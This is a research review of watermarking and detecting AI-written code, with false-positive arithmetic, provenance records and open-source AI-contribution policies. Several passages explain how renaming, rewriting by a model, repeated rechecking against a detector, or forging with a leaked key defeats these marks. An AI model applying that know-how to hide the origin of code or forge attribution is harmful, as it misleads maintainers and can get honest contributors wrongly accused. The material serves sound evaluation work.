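Suresh and colleagues ran the first study devoted to whether watermarks in code survive editing. They had the open-weight models Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B write Python solutions to the HumanEval problems with two kinds of watermark. The scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the green list based on the preceding token, while Unigram uses the same green list at every position.

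The functions averaged around 100 tokens, and on single functions the detector caught fewer than 30% even without edits. Suresh and colleagues therefore pooled three functions at a time and flagged a group if z exceeded 3. They then applied each type of edit five times. These are the percentages caught:

| Edit, applied five times | Llama-7B, changing list | Llama-7B, fixed list | CodeLlama-7B, changing list | CodeLlama-7B, fixed list |
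|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 76 | 82 | 72 |
| Rename a variable or other identifier | 57 | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| Insert a print statement | 58 | 32 | 61 | 26 |
| Insert code that never takes effect | 38 | 1 | 45 | 3 |
| Wrap a statement in error handling | 22 | 11 | 28 | 9 |
| Random mixture of these | 34 | 14 | 35 | 12 |

Only the renaming and the print statements resemble light edits, yet they lower detection by 12 to 22 percentage points for the changing list and by more than 40 for the fixed list. For a maintainer checking a single function, the 30% ceiling before any editing may matter more.

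False positives were at most 1% before the edits, but with the changing list they reached 6% after print statements or useless code were inserted into Llama-7B's programs. A threshold of 3 should give a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The inserted snippets resemble each other, so the increase may come from counting repeated pairs more than once.

### Why the fixed list did worse

The weak result for the fixed list is surprising, because its designers meant it to resist edits. Every position uses the same list, so replacing one token doesn't change whether its neighbours are on the list. According to *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text (2023)*, which introduced the fixed-list method Unigram, this method is twice as robust to edits as the changing list.

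Suresh and colleagues give no reason for the reversal, but repetition in code is a plausible one. Under a fixed list, a name has the same colour everywhere. If the assistant picks `prices` because it is green, all three appearances in `load_prices` count as green, and a single rename to a red name removes all three. Under a changing list, the colour of each appearance depends on the token before it, so less of the excess of green tokens depends on any one name. The promised robustness is measured per token changed, but a single rename in an editor changes every appearance of the name.

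Repetition could also explain the drop to 1% after useless code was inserted. The inserted snippets all share a few tokens, such as `if` and `rand`. If most of those tokens happened to be red on the fixed list, every snippet would have lowered the score, and another key might have given a different result.

The comparison between the schemes may also be slightly unfair. Suresh and colleagues set the green share of the vocabulary to a quarter, but their printed formula for the changing list assumes it is half. If they used the formula as printed, they judged the two schemes by different thresholds.

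### Marks in names

Other researchers hid a short message in the code, such as four bits that identify the provider, instead of working token by token. They usually measure bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector recovers correctly. Guessing gives 50%, so 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect recovery.

*Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents CodeMark, a watermark that puts its whole message in variable names. Based on how the code uses each variable, a neural network replaces its name with one that encodes two bits, for example changing `doc` to `document`. Changing the loops and conditionals of Java functions left bit accuracy at 87%. Renaming a quarter of the variables lowered it to 78%, renaming half to 69%, and renaming all of them to 50%. These figures are almost exactly what random guessing of the bits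 in each renamed variable would produce.

SrcMarker encodes its message by renaming variables and by choosing between equivalent structures, such as a `for` loop and a `while` loop. The structural choices should help the watermark survive renaming, which doesn't change them, but other researchers tested SrcMarker and found that it still depended heavily on names.

### CLASP: comparing the code with a stored original

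*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to place the watermark and to read it. It sorts possible changes into four classes: names, loops, arithmetic and code organisation. Each class carries one bit. To encode a 1, the model makes a change from that class, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. To encode a 0, it makes none.

To read the message, CLASP searches a store of unmarked originals for the closest match. The language model then compares the two versions and works out which changes the marker made. They tested CLASP, SrcMarker and CodeMark on the same Java problems, with these bit accuracies:

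| Method | No edits | Half of variables renamed | All variables renamed | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP | 99.7% | 95.8% | 82.3% | 76.9% |
| SrcMarker | 99.4% | 77.9% | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| CodeMark | 72.5% | 62.1% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

CLASP's accuracy on the JavaScript, C++ and Python problems was 88% to 93% after full renaming and 79% to 83% after rewriting by GPT-4o. Marking did little damage, as at least 99.3% of the marked programs passed their tests in each of the four languages.

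Unlike its rivals, though, CLASP had the stored originals to work from. A provider using it would have to keep everything its assistant writes, as in the retrieval defence that Krishna and colleagues proposed for prose. Li and colleagues said in 2023 that providers usually don't keep generated code. A provider that did might learn most of what it wanted from the search alone. Bit accuracy also doesn't show how often an unmarked human function would seem to carry a message after CLASP compared it with its nearest match.

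Some of the rules make changes that a formatter would undo, such as inserting blank lines and adjusting the spaces around operators. Another rule swaps a function's parameters, which could break other code that calls the function, even if the function's tests still pass.

### SynMark: lists that depend on meaning

In *SynMark*, Xu, Liu and Yin (2026) steer the model as it writes, as green-list watermarks do, but don't tie the lists to the exact preceding tokens. They trained a small network on pairs of equivalent programs, such as a function before and after renaming, to assign matching points to the same category. The category and a secret key determine which part of an eight-bit message the next token should carry and which tokens the software favours. If renaming leaves the category unchanged, the detector can still find the right part of the message.

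SynMark also reduces the boost where it would change which keyword, operator or piece of layout the model generates. When SynMark reads the watermark, a second network gives less weight to tokens it rates as unreliable.

Renaming every identifier lowered bit accuracy from 89% to 82% for CodeLlama and from 87% to 84% for DeepSeek-Coder. Structural changes lowered it more. With a third model, OpenCoder, bit accuracy fell from 80% to 64% after one to three rewrites of loops, conditionals and similar statements. The network had trained on the same families of edits that the test used.

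The new categories don't seem to explain the resistance to renaming. With OpenCoder, adding them and the gentler boost to the older token-based method left average bit accuracy under renaming at 67.5%. It rose to 77.6% only with the reader that weighs tokens by reliability. The new categories and boost did help against structural changes, by about five points.

SynMark reduces the amount of working code more than CLASP does because it intervenes during generation. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 40.2% to 37.0% for OpenCoder, from 22.0% to 19.7% for CodeLlama and from 34.8% to 27.0% for DeepSeek-Coder. Four rival schemes did worse, and CodeLlama solved no more than 8.5% of the problems with any of them.

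With a bit accuracy of 82%, all eight bits would be right only about a fifth of the time if the errors were independent. The tests give no false-positive rate, because they assume that the code carries a mark and measure only how accurately its bits can be read. They also leave out regeneration by another model.

### RoCoMark: training against rewriting

*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive rewriting. The system marks finished code by choosing variable names and a structural form, and a neural network later reads a four-bit message from the result. During training, a language model rewrites the marked code and looks for prompts that destroy the message, while the marking system learns to preserve it by relying on features that rewriting tends to leave unchanged.

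In the paper's worked example, RoCoMark turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop and renamed the variables. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then rewrote the function, changing the names again but keeping the `while` loop, and the watermark reader recovered all four bits. SrcMarker and RoSeMary, another trained system, had left the original `for` loop in place, and neither system's message survived intact.

Renaming half of the variables lowered RoCoMark's AUROC on the MBPP exercises from roughly 0.97 to about 0.90. When five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the code, the average AUROC fell to 0.742. Zhang and colleagues give full error rates for one of the five, MiMo-V2.5-Pro. RoCoMark caught 46.4% of its rewrites, with a false-positive rate of 4.6%, while RoSeMary caught 40.6% and SrcMarker caught 36.2%. These figures cover only rewrites that still passed the tests, the ones a contributor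 would keep.

The false-positive rate depends largely on the length of the message. The detector reports a mark only if all four bits match, and a random message matches one time in 16, or about 6%. Matching alone would require at least seven bits to bring the rate below 1%, but longer messages are harder to fit into a program. MATRIX, the system by Nie and colleagues, could fit a seven-bit code into only 361 of 760 programs.

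More than 99.7% of the programs still worked after RoCoMark marked them, but maintainers care about more than passing tests. In the worked example, the marked function's parameters are called `ENDPOINTS` and `N`, and its loop variable is `I`. A reviewer might well ask for better names, and changing them would remove part of the mark.

### Renaming and rewriting are different tests

CLASP and RoCoMark each did better than SrcMarker in tests that treated both methods' marked code the same way, but the tests differ too much to rank the two. CLASP's tests relied on stored originals, covered Java and other languages, and measured bit accuracy. RoCoMark's tests covered Python, used newer rewriting models, and measured detection rates. SynMark has no test in common with either.

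In tests by Nie and colleagues, the MATRIX watermark survived light edits much more often than rewriting by a language model. MATRIX writes its message once in the names and once in the structure of the code, so that either copy can replace the other. It detected 96% to 99% of marked programs after random renaming and 97% to 100% after reformatting. After GPT-4o rewrote the code, it detected 54% of the HumanEval programs and 51% of the MBPP ones. Renaming a few variables and running a formatter would therefore probably not remove such a mark, but asking a chatbot to rewrite the code would have about an even chance of removing it.

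*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking (2026)* reports that strong models choose all the names, operators and structure afresh when they rewrite code, so a mark added after generation cannot survive. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did the rewriting, 32.8% of the marks survived, which the paper attributes to incomplete refactoring. RoCoMark's results, however, suggest that even current models keep some structural choices, at least in short exercises. *SWaRL (2026)* reports AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.88 on MBPP after refactoring, but the two refactoring models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

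If the second model's provider also watermarks its output, a rewrite would replace one watermark with another, and the maintainer could still learn that AI was involved.

### Who places the mark and who can read it

Better designs can make a mark harder to remove, but a provider still has to add it. With a green list, the software that picks the tokens adds the mark. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that software and can leave out the marking step. Such a user would also have to choose to run any system that marks finished code. A developer might try to train a mark into the model's weights instead, but the user could switch to a model without one.

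Reading the mark requires the right key and, for some designs, also the model or a store of originals. A maintainer who doesn't know which assistant a contributor used would have to ask several providers, and each could check only for its own mark. A positive result would be strong evidence that a particular generator produced the text if the mark's false-positive rate is low and nobody else can forge it.

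Sharing the key more widely would make checking easier but weaken that evidence. Lee and colleagues warn that someone who learns the rule could put a model's mark on any text they choose, for instance to make harmful material look like that model's work. A contributor with the key could also edit and recheck a function until the mark disappeared, much as the MIST program repeatedly queried a style detector. A provider can keep the key secret and answer queries itself, but the project then depends on it to keep the service running and limit how often people can query it.

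The researchers in all these experiments added the marks themselves, either to the output of open-weight models or to finished code. Their results don't show whether any major provider marks the code its assistant writes today, though the EU's marking duty gives some providers a reason to. Without knowing this, a maintainer who finds no mark in the contributor's function can't tell whether a person wrote it, editing removed the mark, or the assistant never added one.

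## When a detector's score is enough to act on

Suppose the maintainer's detector flags the contributor's function. The score can be strong enough for one purpose and far too weak for another. The maintainer might penalise the contributor by rejecting the function or banning them from the project. A milder option is to read the function before other submissions, without assuming anything about who wrote it. A researcher with the same detector might only want to estimate how much of the project's code is AI-written, and never look at this function.

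Penalising someone and inspecting their code both require weighing two errors, flagging human work and missing AI work. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, say that anyone putting a prose detector into use must consider both error rates. Suppose a project thinks that wrongly acting on a human file does k times as much harm as ignoring an undisclosed AI-involved one, and let p be the probability that a flagged file really is AI-involved. Acting on the flag then does less harm on average if

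$$p>\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, acting on a score is justified only when p, the probability that the code is AI-written, exceeds 90%. If acting only means ten minutes of extra reading, and missing AI code adds an hour of work later, the ratio of the two harms, k, is 1/6 and p needs to exceed just 14%. Estimating the share of AI-written code in a population requires accurate true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), but not a high p, since nobody acts on any single file.

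### Accusing a contributor

If a project checks 1,000 files, 50 of them AI-involved, with a threshold that flags 1% of human files, the 950 human files produce about 10 false flags. If the detector catches 47.1% of the AI-involved files, the average rate that Xu and colleagues measured, it also produces about 24 correct flags, so 71% of all flags are right. At 21.4%, their rate with comments left out of the scoring, it produces about 11 correct flags, and 53% of all flags are right. At 6.4%, their rate for code tokens alone, only 25% are right.

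The two lower rates are illustrations that come from ignoring some tokens in unedited files, and nobody measured them on code that a person had edited. They still show that when the trace is hidden, the detector misses more AI code and each flag becomes less reliable, because the correct flags disappear while the false ones stay. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a detector that misses a lot of AI code is right when it does flag something.

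If π is the share of files that are AI-involved, the probability that a flag is right is

$$p=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

At a 1% FPR, this gives:

| AI-involved share of files | Flags that are right, TPR 47.1% | TPR 21.4% | TPR 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| 5% | 71% | 53% | 25% |
| 30% | 95% | 90% | 73% |

Where AI-involved code is common, even a weak detector is usually right when it flags something. But projects that ban such code probably receive less of it, so a detector's flags are less reliable in the projects with the harshest penalties.

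The share of flags that are correct also depends on how AI was used. If 5% of files involved AI and models had written those files from specifications, 81% of flags would be correct, given that the detector caught 79.4% of such files. If models had only filled gaps in human-written files, of which the detector caught 5.7%, only 23% of flags would be correct.

If 5% of files are AI-written, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.28% for 90% of flagged files to be AI-written, even if the true positive rate stayed at 47.1%. The true positive rate would fall, because a stricter threshold also catches less AI code. Such a threshold is also hard to set. Xu and colleagues had 2,541 human-written files in their test set, and 0.28% of those is about seven, so the threshold would depend on a few unusual files.

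Prolific contributors are also more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. At a 1% false positive rate, someone who submits 50 files of their own work has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, though, because people repeat their habits from file to file. The detector might repeatedly flag one honest contributor and never flag another, so a second flag on the same person is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

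### False alarms on code that people wrote

A project that sets its threshold at 1% FPR may get a different rate on its own code. Xu and colleagues set thresholds for four versions of their detector on 2,031 human files, then applied them unchanged to 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The versions flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of these files, so the thresholds carried over well. Thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy instead flagged 4.7% to 10.0%, which would mean 45 to 95 false flags in the 1,000-file example.

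The averages hide large differences between programming languages. These are the percentages of human files that each version flagged at the stricter thresholds:

| Version of the detector | All languages | Python | C | Dart | Objective-C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 0.00 |
| 8-line blocks | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 3.53 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
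| 16-line blocks | 0.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 4.31 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Line by line | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| *Number of files* | 19,445 | 3,038 | 1,721 | 255 | 213 | 133 |

The two highest rates, 4.31% for Dart and 3.29% for Objective-C, are imprecise because they come from only 11 and seven flagged files. The 2.21% for C comes from 38 flagged files and is harder to dismiss, particularly for a project like the Linux kernel, which is mostly in C. Xu and colleagues warn that a single threshold disadvantages people who write in less-represented languages. The rates don't follow that pattern consistently, since C is common and the detectors flagged almost no Rust. The detector version with the lowest overall rate is also the worst on C and Dart, so a project would have to test the exact version it plans to use on human-written code in its own language.

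Testing a detector also requires code known to be written by humans. Files from before 2022 are a safe choice, but people who have spent years reading model output may write differently now. Newer files could show whether they do, but nobody can be sure who wrote them.

With a false-positive rate of 17.33% on single lines, the detector would wrongly flag about 52 lines in a 300-line human-written file. Xu and colleagues chose the line threshold to maximise F1, so a project could use a stricter one to flag fewer human lines, though it would miss more AI lines. They say that highlighting lines for a reviewer at the original threshold would present unreliable evidence "as if it were localized proof".

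### Choosing what to read first

A detector too weak to support a penalty can still help a reviewer decide where to start. At a TPR of 47.1%, the detector in the example flags 33 of the 1,000 files, and 24 of those are AI-involved. A random selection of 33 files would include about two. At a TPR of 6.4%, it flags 13 files, and three are AI-involved, which is still five times better than chance. But it misses the other 47 AI-involved files. A project that asks questions only about flagged files will never discover these misses, so it should also ask about a random sample of the rest.

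*Argus* (2026) describes a system of this kind for large programming courses. Staff use its score to decide which students' work to review, and never treat a high score as evidence of misconduct. Some students score high for innocent reasons. Those who have programmed before or are repeating the course may use features it hasn't taught yet. Others draft code in a separate editor and paste in whole sections, which looks like a suspicious burst of work. Staff can sort out many such cases because they see the student's full working history. A maintainer who sees only the finished function has to ask the contributor.

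Whether AI involvement is a good reason to inspect code depends on what the reviewer is looking for. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers' comments credit to AI with older human code from the same repositories. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for defects and security problems, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of the AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of the human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common in both overall, but more common in the AI code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby. Developers made more follow-up changes to the AI code over the next 30 and 90 days.

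*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that developers later reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For another agent, OpenHands, the rates were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans. Sorting submissions by how machine-like they look would therefore not reliably put the worst code first, and a project worried about defects would do better to scan every submission for them. But the study covers only AI use that left a visible sign, and people who hide their AI use may be less careful.

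### Estimating how much code is AI-written

The share of files that a detector flags is a mixture of correct and false flags, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. Solving for π gives the estimate:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

If 30% of files are AI-involved, a detector with a TPR of 47.1% and an FPR of 1% flags 14.8% of them, and the formula recovers the 30%. If edits have cut the TPR to 21.4% without the researcher knowing, the detector flags only 7.1% of the files, and the formula gives an estimate of (7.1 − 1)/(47.1 − 1), or about 13%. Collecting more files doesn't help, because the error comes from using the wrong TPR rather than from chance.

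In this example, the measured share is 0.44 times the true share, whatever the true share is. A rising trend would still show up as long as people edit about as much at the end as at the start. A comparison between two groups could be badly wrong if one of them edits more.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used this correction on Python functions from GitHub. To train the classifier, they took human-written functions, many from 2018, and had one model describe each function and another write a new one from the description. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.964 on functions held back from training. They then applied it to 31 million functions and estimated the AI-written share among US contributors at 30.1% in December 2024. The 2026 version in *Science* gives 29%, based on over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers.

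There is decent evidence that false positives didn't produce this result. The estimate for 2020 is about zero, as it should be. In the years before AI coding tools, any differences between developers in detected AI use had to come from false positives, and those differences didn't predict how much the developers produced. The estimated share also jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which a gradual change in human style wouldn't explain.

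The true positive rate is less certain. It comes from unedited output by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, but developers can rework a function before they commit it. Daniotti and colleagues counted only functions with more than 80% of their lines changed in a commit, which excludes small changes to existing functions but not AI-written functions edited before the commit. If such edits hide some AI code, the true share was above 29%.

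Mao and colleagues compared AI-credited and human code in real repositories on 77 measures and found only small differences, smaller than earlier laboratory studies had reported. They suggest that developers revise what a model produces until it fits the project. Their measures are fairly coarse, so a classifier might still find differences they don't capture.

Unequal editing could also distort comparisons between groups. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the researchers' institute, reports that less experienced programmers use AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%. Suppose both groups used it for 37%, but experienced programmers reworked the code more, reducing the gap between TPR and FPR by about a quarter. The formula would then estimate their use at roughly 27%. The study doesn't show that this happened,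 but it has no measurement that rules it out.

A detector with unknown error rates can produce an implausible trend. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DetectCodeGPT on yearly snapshots of eight projects from October 2021 to October 2025. The share of code it flagged fell over time, even though AI coding tools became common in that period. When the threshold was loosened by 20%, the detector flagged over 90% of the code. Ji and colleagues had no labelled code from these projects, so they couldn't correct for the detector's errors, and they present the results only as a proxy. They suggest that the detector may have undercounted AI-written code because it came from newer models or because people had revised it.

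The results of Xu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the decline. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human files, DetectCodeGPT flagged at most 0.2% of the files that recent models had written from scratch. If a detector flags AI code less often than human code, the share of code it flags falls as AI use grows. This may not explain Ji and colleagues' result, because they used a different threshold and different code.

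Other researchers count the signs that AI tools and their users leave behind instead of judging style. Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments crediting any of eleven AI tools, then removed irrelevant matches with fixed rules and a language model. Hand checks of 100 files from each stage found that 88 and 85 were AI-involved. When they narrowed the files to the functions that the comments described, 87 of 100 were correct. These checks don't measure how much AI code lacks such a comment, and Mao and colleagues don't estimate the total share of AI code.

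Counts of AI-written commits can miss a very large share of them. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits when they searched only for Claude Code's own account. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, which is still a lower bound. The account search alone had found 3.3% of that total. In projects with at least one commit credited to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots.

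Counts by project show similar growth. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of coding agents in October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports more than twice that rate in a sample of newer projects and found strong signs that some use went undetected. Renaming variables doesn't affect any of these counts, but they miss anyone who leaves no trace of using AI.

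### Do imperfect detectors still deter people?

A detector might change behaviour even if it misses most AI code. At a TPR of 21.4%, a detector has about a 91% chance of flagging at least one of ten undeclared AI-involved files from the same person, if the results are independent. Even at 6.4%, the chance is 48%. A contributor who cares about their standing may decide that declaring the code is easier. This argument is most convincing for people who submit a lot of model output without reading it, because they are unlikely to edit it first. They also probably waste more of the reviewers' time than anyone else.

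But someone who submits ten files of their own work also has about a 10% chance of a false flag at a 1% FPR. If a project penalises everyone it flags, a contributor's incentive to follow the rule, per file, is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times\text{penalty}$$

A project could make up for a low TPR with a harsher penalty, but honest people who are falsely flagged would suffer it too. The harsher penalty raises k in the earlier rule, so the project needs better evidence before it acts.

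The TPR also varies from person to person. An evader can run a public detector on a function and keep editing until the score drops, as the MIST program did automatically, and a penalty hardly deters someone whose risk of being caught is close to zero. The detector would mostly catch people who were careless, didn't know about the rule, or didn't think they had anything to hide. Searching for credits to AI has the same weakness. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), whose search method Mao and colleagues extended, notes that it mainly found developers who had deliberately acknowledged AI help. Developers would soon stop writing such comments if a project punished them for it.

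Some honest contributors also run a higher risk of being flagged than others. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* points out that people learning English may legitimately use AI to translate or polish their own work. A programmer might write a function without AI, then ask a model to improve the English in the comments. Xu and colleagues' detector caught 22.9% of AI-involved files from the comments alone, so it could plausibly flag this programmer's file too. The flag would even be correct under the any-part definition, although a person wrote all of the working code.

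If newcomers use AI more, they will also receive more correct flags. They shouldn't receive more false ones, but they may find those harder to answer because, unlike long-standing contributors, they can't point to years of accepted work in the project.

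## Disclosure and records made when the code is written

A project doesn't have to infer where a function came from if the contributor or their tool recorded its origin when the code was written. Light edits don't alter that record, but someone can omit it, falsify it or separate it from the code.

### Four kinds of record

The weakest kind of record is the contributor's own statement, usually a sentence in the description of a pull request (a proposed change that others review online). *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from popular open-source projects. These policies name 105 places for disclosure, of which 68 are pull request descriptions and 28 are commit messages.

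A contributor who says that AI helped is probably telling the truth, since few people gain by lying about that. The lack of such a statement is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the code, because leaving it out takes no effort. A statement in a pull request description can also get lost, because the description is kept on the hosting site and normally isn't included when someone downloads the project's history.

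A commit trailer is a line in a fixed format at the end of a commit message, such as "Assisted-by: LLM". Programs can search for trailers, which are copied with the project's history. Git, which most projects use to store that history, derives each commit's identifier partly from its message, so nobody can change a published trailer without also changing the identifier. Before publication, though, anyone who handles the change can add or delete the line. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer by default, so users have to omit it deliberately. Hora and colleagues found that the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any such tag. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reported that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping "Assisted-by" lines from patches before applying them.

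An editor or agent can also log its own work automatically, saving the prompts, the code it produced and the time. Comparing the log with the finished commit shows which parts came from the tool. SWE-chat used this comparison to measure how many of the agents' lines survived. But a log covers only one tool. If the contributor pastes in a function from a chatbot in a browser, the editor can record the paste but not who wrote the text. The contributor can also easily switch off, edit or delete a log kept on their own computer.

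Some projects ask the model to log its own role in writing the code. Hora and colleagues describe a file in SHAP, a library for explaining machine-learning predictions, with instructions for Claude to classify its contributions as autonomous, assisted or advised. This works only if the model follows the instructions and classifies its role correctly.

The strongest kind of record carries a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone check that the record hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The TODO Group, a community for people who manage companies' open-source work, describes an experimental system called OpenFab. It works in five steps:

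1. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with tests that a machine can run.
2. It writes or changes the code.
3. It runs the tests.
4. If they pass, it signs a record of how it produced the code.
5. A set number of people must approve the change before it joins the project.

The record is kept with the code, so people can check it offline or after the project moves to another host.

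A valid signature doesn't make the record true, because a contributor who holds the key can sign a false statement. If a separate service holds the key, the contributor can't alter the record, but can still use another model and submit its code without a record. All four kinds of record can therefore provide evidence that AI was involved, but none can establish that it wasn't.

### Keeping the prompts

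In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, asked developers to record much more than a trailer does. It published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* (FOSS is free and open-source software), which its staff drafted with volunteers (*LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, 2026). According to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Положите промпты рядом с кодом* ("Put the prompts beside the code"), the recommendations ask developers to record the AI system's name, the model version and the extent of its involvement in the commit notes. They also ask developers to keep the prompts and a description of how they worked with the model, as they would keep source code.

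Prompts would help a reviewer see what the contributor asked for and which decisions they left to the model, but they are less useful as proof. As the TODO Group points out, the same prompt can produce different code each time, so nobody can confirm a published prompt by running it again. A contributor could also publish a tidied version of the conversation. Prompts may contain private material, such as a customer's data or an unpublished security flaw, which the contributor would have to remove.

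### What later edits do to the record

A trailer applies to a whole commit, not to particular lines. People usually check who wrote a line with git's "blame" command, which finds the last commit that changed it, so light edits can make the result very misleading.

Take the `load_prices` function after its first five light edits. It has eleven lines, and only two of them are exactly as the assistant wrote them. How many lines seem to come from AI depends on how the contributor saved the work:

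| How the contributor saved the work | Lines traced to a commit with the trailer |
|---|---|
| The assistant's version with a trailer, then the edits in a second commit without one | 2 of 11 |
| All the edits first, then one commit with a trailer | 11 of 11 |
| Two commits combined into one, keeping the trailer | 11 of 11 |
| Two commits combined into one, losing the trailer | 0 of 11 |

The code is identical in all four cases and retains 84% of the assistant's original tokens. The most careful record-keeping, in the first case, produces a misleadingly low count because renaming a variable assigns the whole line to the contributor. Projects often combine, or "squash", commits when they accept a pull request, and whoever writes the combined message decides which trailers to keep. An ordinary merge keeps the original commits and their trailers.

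Moving or copying code can also hide which commit first added it. If someone moves the function into another file, blame normally traces all eleven lines to the commit that moved them. Git can search for copied lines, but only if the user requests this, and it can't trace code copied into a project that doesn't have the original history.

A log of the assistant's output is more useful after light edits than a signature tied to a file's exact contents. The log contains the original text, so a reviewer can compare it with the current version token by token and see that most of it survived. The signature stops matching after a single variable is renamed. The reviewer then knows that the file has changed, but needs another record to learn what changed and who changed it.

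Trailers are therefore more useful for telling a reviewer that AI helped with a change than for tracking AI-written lines over several years. LLVM, a project that develops compiler tools, asks contributors in its *AI Tool Use Policy* to label contributions with substantial amounts of generated content. The labels are meant to help reviewers, "and not to track which parts of LLVM are generated".

### What open-source projects require

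In the first broad survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found 118 policies on AI contributions across 1,000 popular repositories. Of these policies, 78% allow AI help and 22% discourage it; 51% require disclosure, and 74% require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews and understands the code. Most of the repositories had no such policy, so only about 6% of the 1,000 required disclosure.

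Even that figure may be slightly high. Hora and Robbes list Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, among the projects that require disclosure, but the sentence they quote only encourages it. They also say it is unclear how often contributors follow these rules.

The larger study of 281 policies found that 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code, 14.9% forbid it, and 48.8% require disclosure. Another 4.6% state that disclosure isn't required, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure. The rise from 78% in the earlier study to 83.3% doesn't establish that projects are becoming more permissive, because the later study covered twice as many repositories, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and counted only outright bans, while the earlier one also counted policies that merely discourage AI.

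Projects change these rules often. Of the 92 AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026 and about half had already been revised. They quote a rule from the search engine Meilisearch that requires contributors to disclose any use of generative AI. By 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that lists projects with AI bans, was quoting a Meilisearch rule against any AI-generated content from outside contributors.

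Projects also disagree on how to record AI use. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks contributors for an "Assisted-by" trailer with the tool and model, and tells them not to use "Co-authored-by". Apache Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, accepts "Co-authored-by". An agent's default trailer can therefore satisfy one project and break another's rules. Many policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" AI use without defining those terms. The Godot game engine's policy sets a rough threshold, presuming that changes of under 15 lines are trivial unless someone shows otherwise. The assistant's 12-line version of `load_prices` would fall below that threshold.

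### How projects enforce the rules

None of the rules discussed here names a detector. Maintainers mostly rely on contributors' honesty and their own suspicions.

In the Linux kernel, contributions made with AI help should carry the "Assisted-by" trailer. The kernel's documentation also forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can certify the right to submit the code. The main threat against omitting "Assisted-by" was a warning in the kernel's guide to submitting patches that this "may impede the acceptance of your work". It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy shipped with Linux 7.0 and grew out of a promise to write something down, without a commitment to enforce it.

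LLVM has a more detailed procedure, but it depends just as much on judgement. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking why the change is worth reviewing. Maintainers can also label the contribution "extractive", meaning that it takes more of the project's time than it is worth. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. Maintainers can follow most of this procedure without knowing whether AI wrote the code, since they can judge whether a change is too long or its contributor can't answer questions.

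Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, held a vote on AI-written contributions that ended on 28 August 2026. The first option in its *General Resolution* (2026) would have banned contributions written with a language model. An option called "Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions" was ranked above the ban by 273 voters and below it by 111 (Debian, 2026). The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI and makes disclosure voluntary, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Whoever submits the code remains responsible for its quality and licensing. Pogorelec notes that Debian added no new check, so reviewers still have only the code itself to examine.

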